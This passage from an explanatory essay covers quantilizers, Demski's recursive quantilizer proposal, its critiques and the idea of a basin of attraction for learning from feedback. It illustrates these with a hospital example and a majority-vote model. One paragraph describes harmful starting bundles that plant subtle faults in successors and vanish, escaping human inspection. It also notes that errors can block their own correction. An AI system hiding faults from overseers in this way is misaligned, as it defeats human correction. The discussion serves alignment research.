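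Somebody also has to specify the safe distribution. Demski mentions modelling human behaviour, on the assumption that people rarely do anything catastrophic. But the hospital would need to know how rarely. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in a million, it would have to check about three million summaries and find no catastrophes. A quantilizer therefore depends less on a good value function and more on a good safe distribution.

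### Recursive quantilizers

Demski proposes learning the value function, the safe distribution and the fraction as well, using more quantilizers. Each item in the system is a bundle of a possible answer, a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction. The system chooses each new bundle using the value function from one existing bundle, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from a third.

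New bundles then help choose later ones. After enough rounds, the mix of bundles may stop changing. The system draws a bundle from this stable mix and gives its answer to the user. Because every level uses the same kind of bundle, a lesson about how to judge value functions can affect them all.

Many stable mixes are possible, some of them useless or dangerous, and the starting mix determines which one the system reaches. Feedback changes the probabilities of the starting mixes. If a doctor rejects an answer, the system gives less weight to the starting mixes that tend to produce it. Demski admits that this would take a huge amount of computing, because the system would have to run the whole process many times to find out where each starting mix leads.

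Demski also reports the attempt's shortcomings, the worst of which is that it can't reinterpret feedback. Once the system has turned the doctor's comment into a change in probabilities, that change is permanent, even if the system later learns what she meant.

The starting mix may still be a level that people can't properly correct. Harmful bundles at the start could choose harmless-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear, so people who examined the final mix would not find the bundles that caused the faults. People could remove harmful bundles from the starting mix by hand, but the system wouldn't learn from this to distrust similar ones.

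Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the proposal in 2021 and repeated these two criticisms. They also questioned the ideas behind it. They argued that learning what people mean by their feedback only restates the problem, since people would have to teach that with more imperfect feedback. A preference for simplicity at every level would still need something to correct how the system applies it. And a system that examines itself depends heavily on its initial assumptions, so two such systems might reach different conclusions about the same feedback. They found none of the methods satisfying but didn't count this against the essay, which sets out a research programme rather than a solution.

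### A basin of attraction

Demski hopes the starting point doesn't have to be perfect. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. If good values have such a basin, a system that starts with a roughly correct understanding of feedback will use feedback to correct its remaining mistakes, but a system that starts outside the basin may use the same feedback in ways that make it worse.

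A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a system misreads a share x of its feedback, and in each round it replaces every reading with the majority verdict of three readings that err independently. The share it misreads becomes 3x² − 2x³. If x starts at 10%, it falls to 2.8% after one round and 0.2% after two. If it starts at 60%, it rises to 65% and then 72%. The basin includes every starting point below 50%. But if the three readings always make the same mistakes, x never changes and there is no basin, so shared errors limit self-correction just as they limit panels.

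In the comments on Demski's essay, one reader doubts that the approach gains much unless the starting point is already "benign in a quite strong sense". Another proposes that the system treat everything people give it, including its source code, as an attempt to communicate. The system could then recognise some errors in its code as errors, and a better model of how people communicate would widen the basin. Demski objects that the system might never get beyond the model of communication it started with. The commenter largely agrees and says there is "essentially no theory" to show that it would get beyond that model.

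Demski hopes that a basin exists but does not show that it does. Researchers could look for one by making many copies of a system, planting errors of known kinds and sizes in them, giving all the copies the same imperfect feedback, and measuring whether the errors shrink from round to round. A basin would appear as a range of starting errors from which nearly every copy recovers. Some of the planted errors should affect how the system interprets corrections, since those are the most likely to prevent their own correction. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with more capable systems, because the basin might shrink or disappear as capability increases.

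In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues on retraining in rounds, systems that continued from an over-optimised version did not recover, so the starting point may matter. But that experiment had a fixed labeller to supply the right answers, and the hospital would need to test its copies against what patients had understood.
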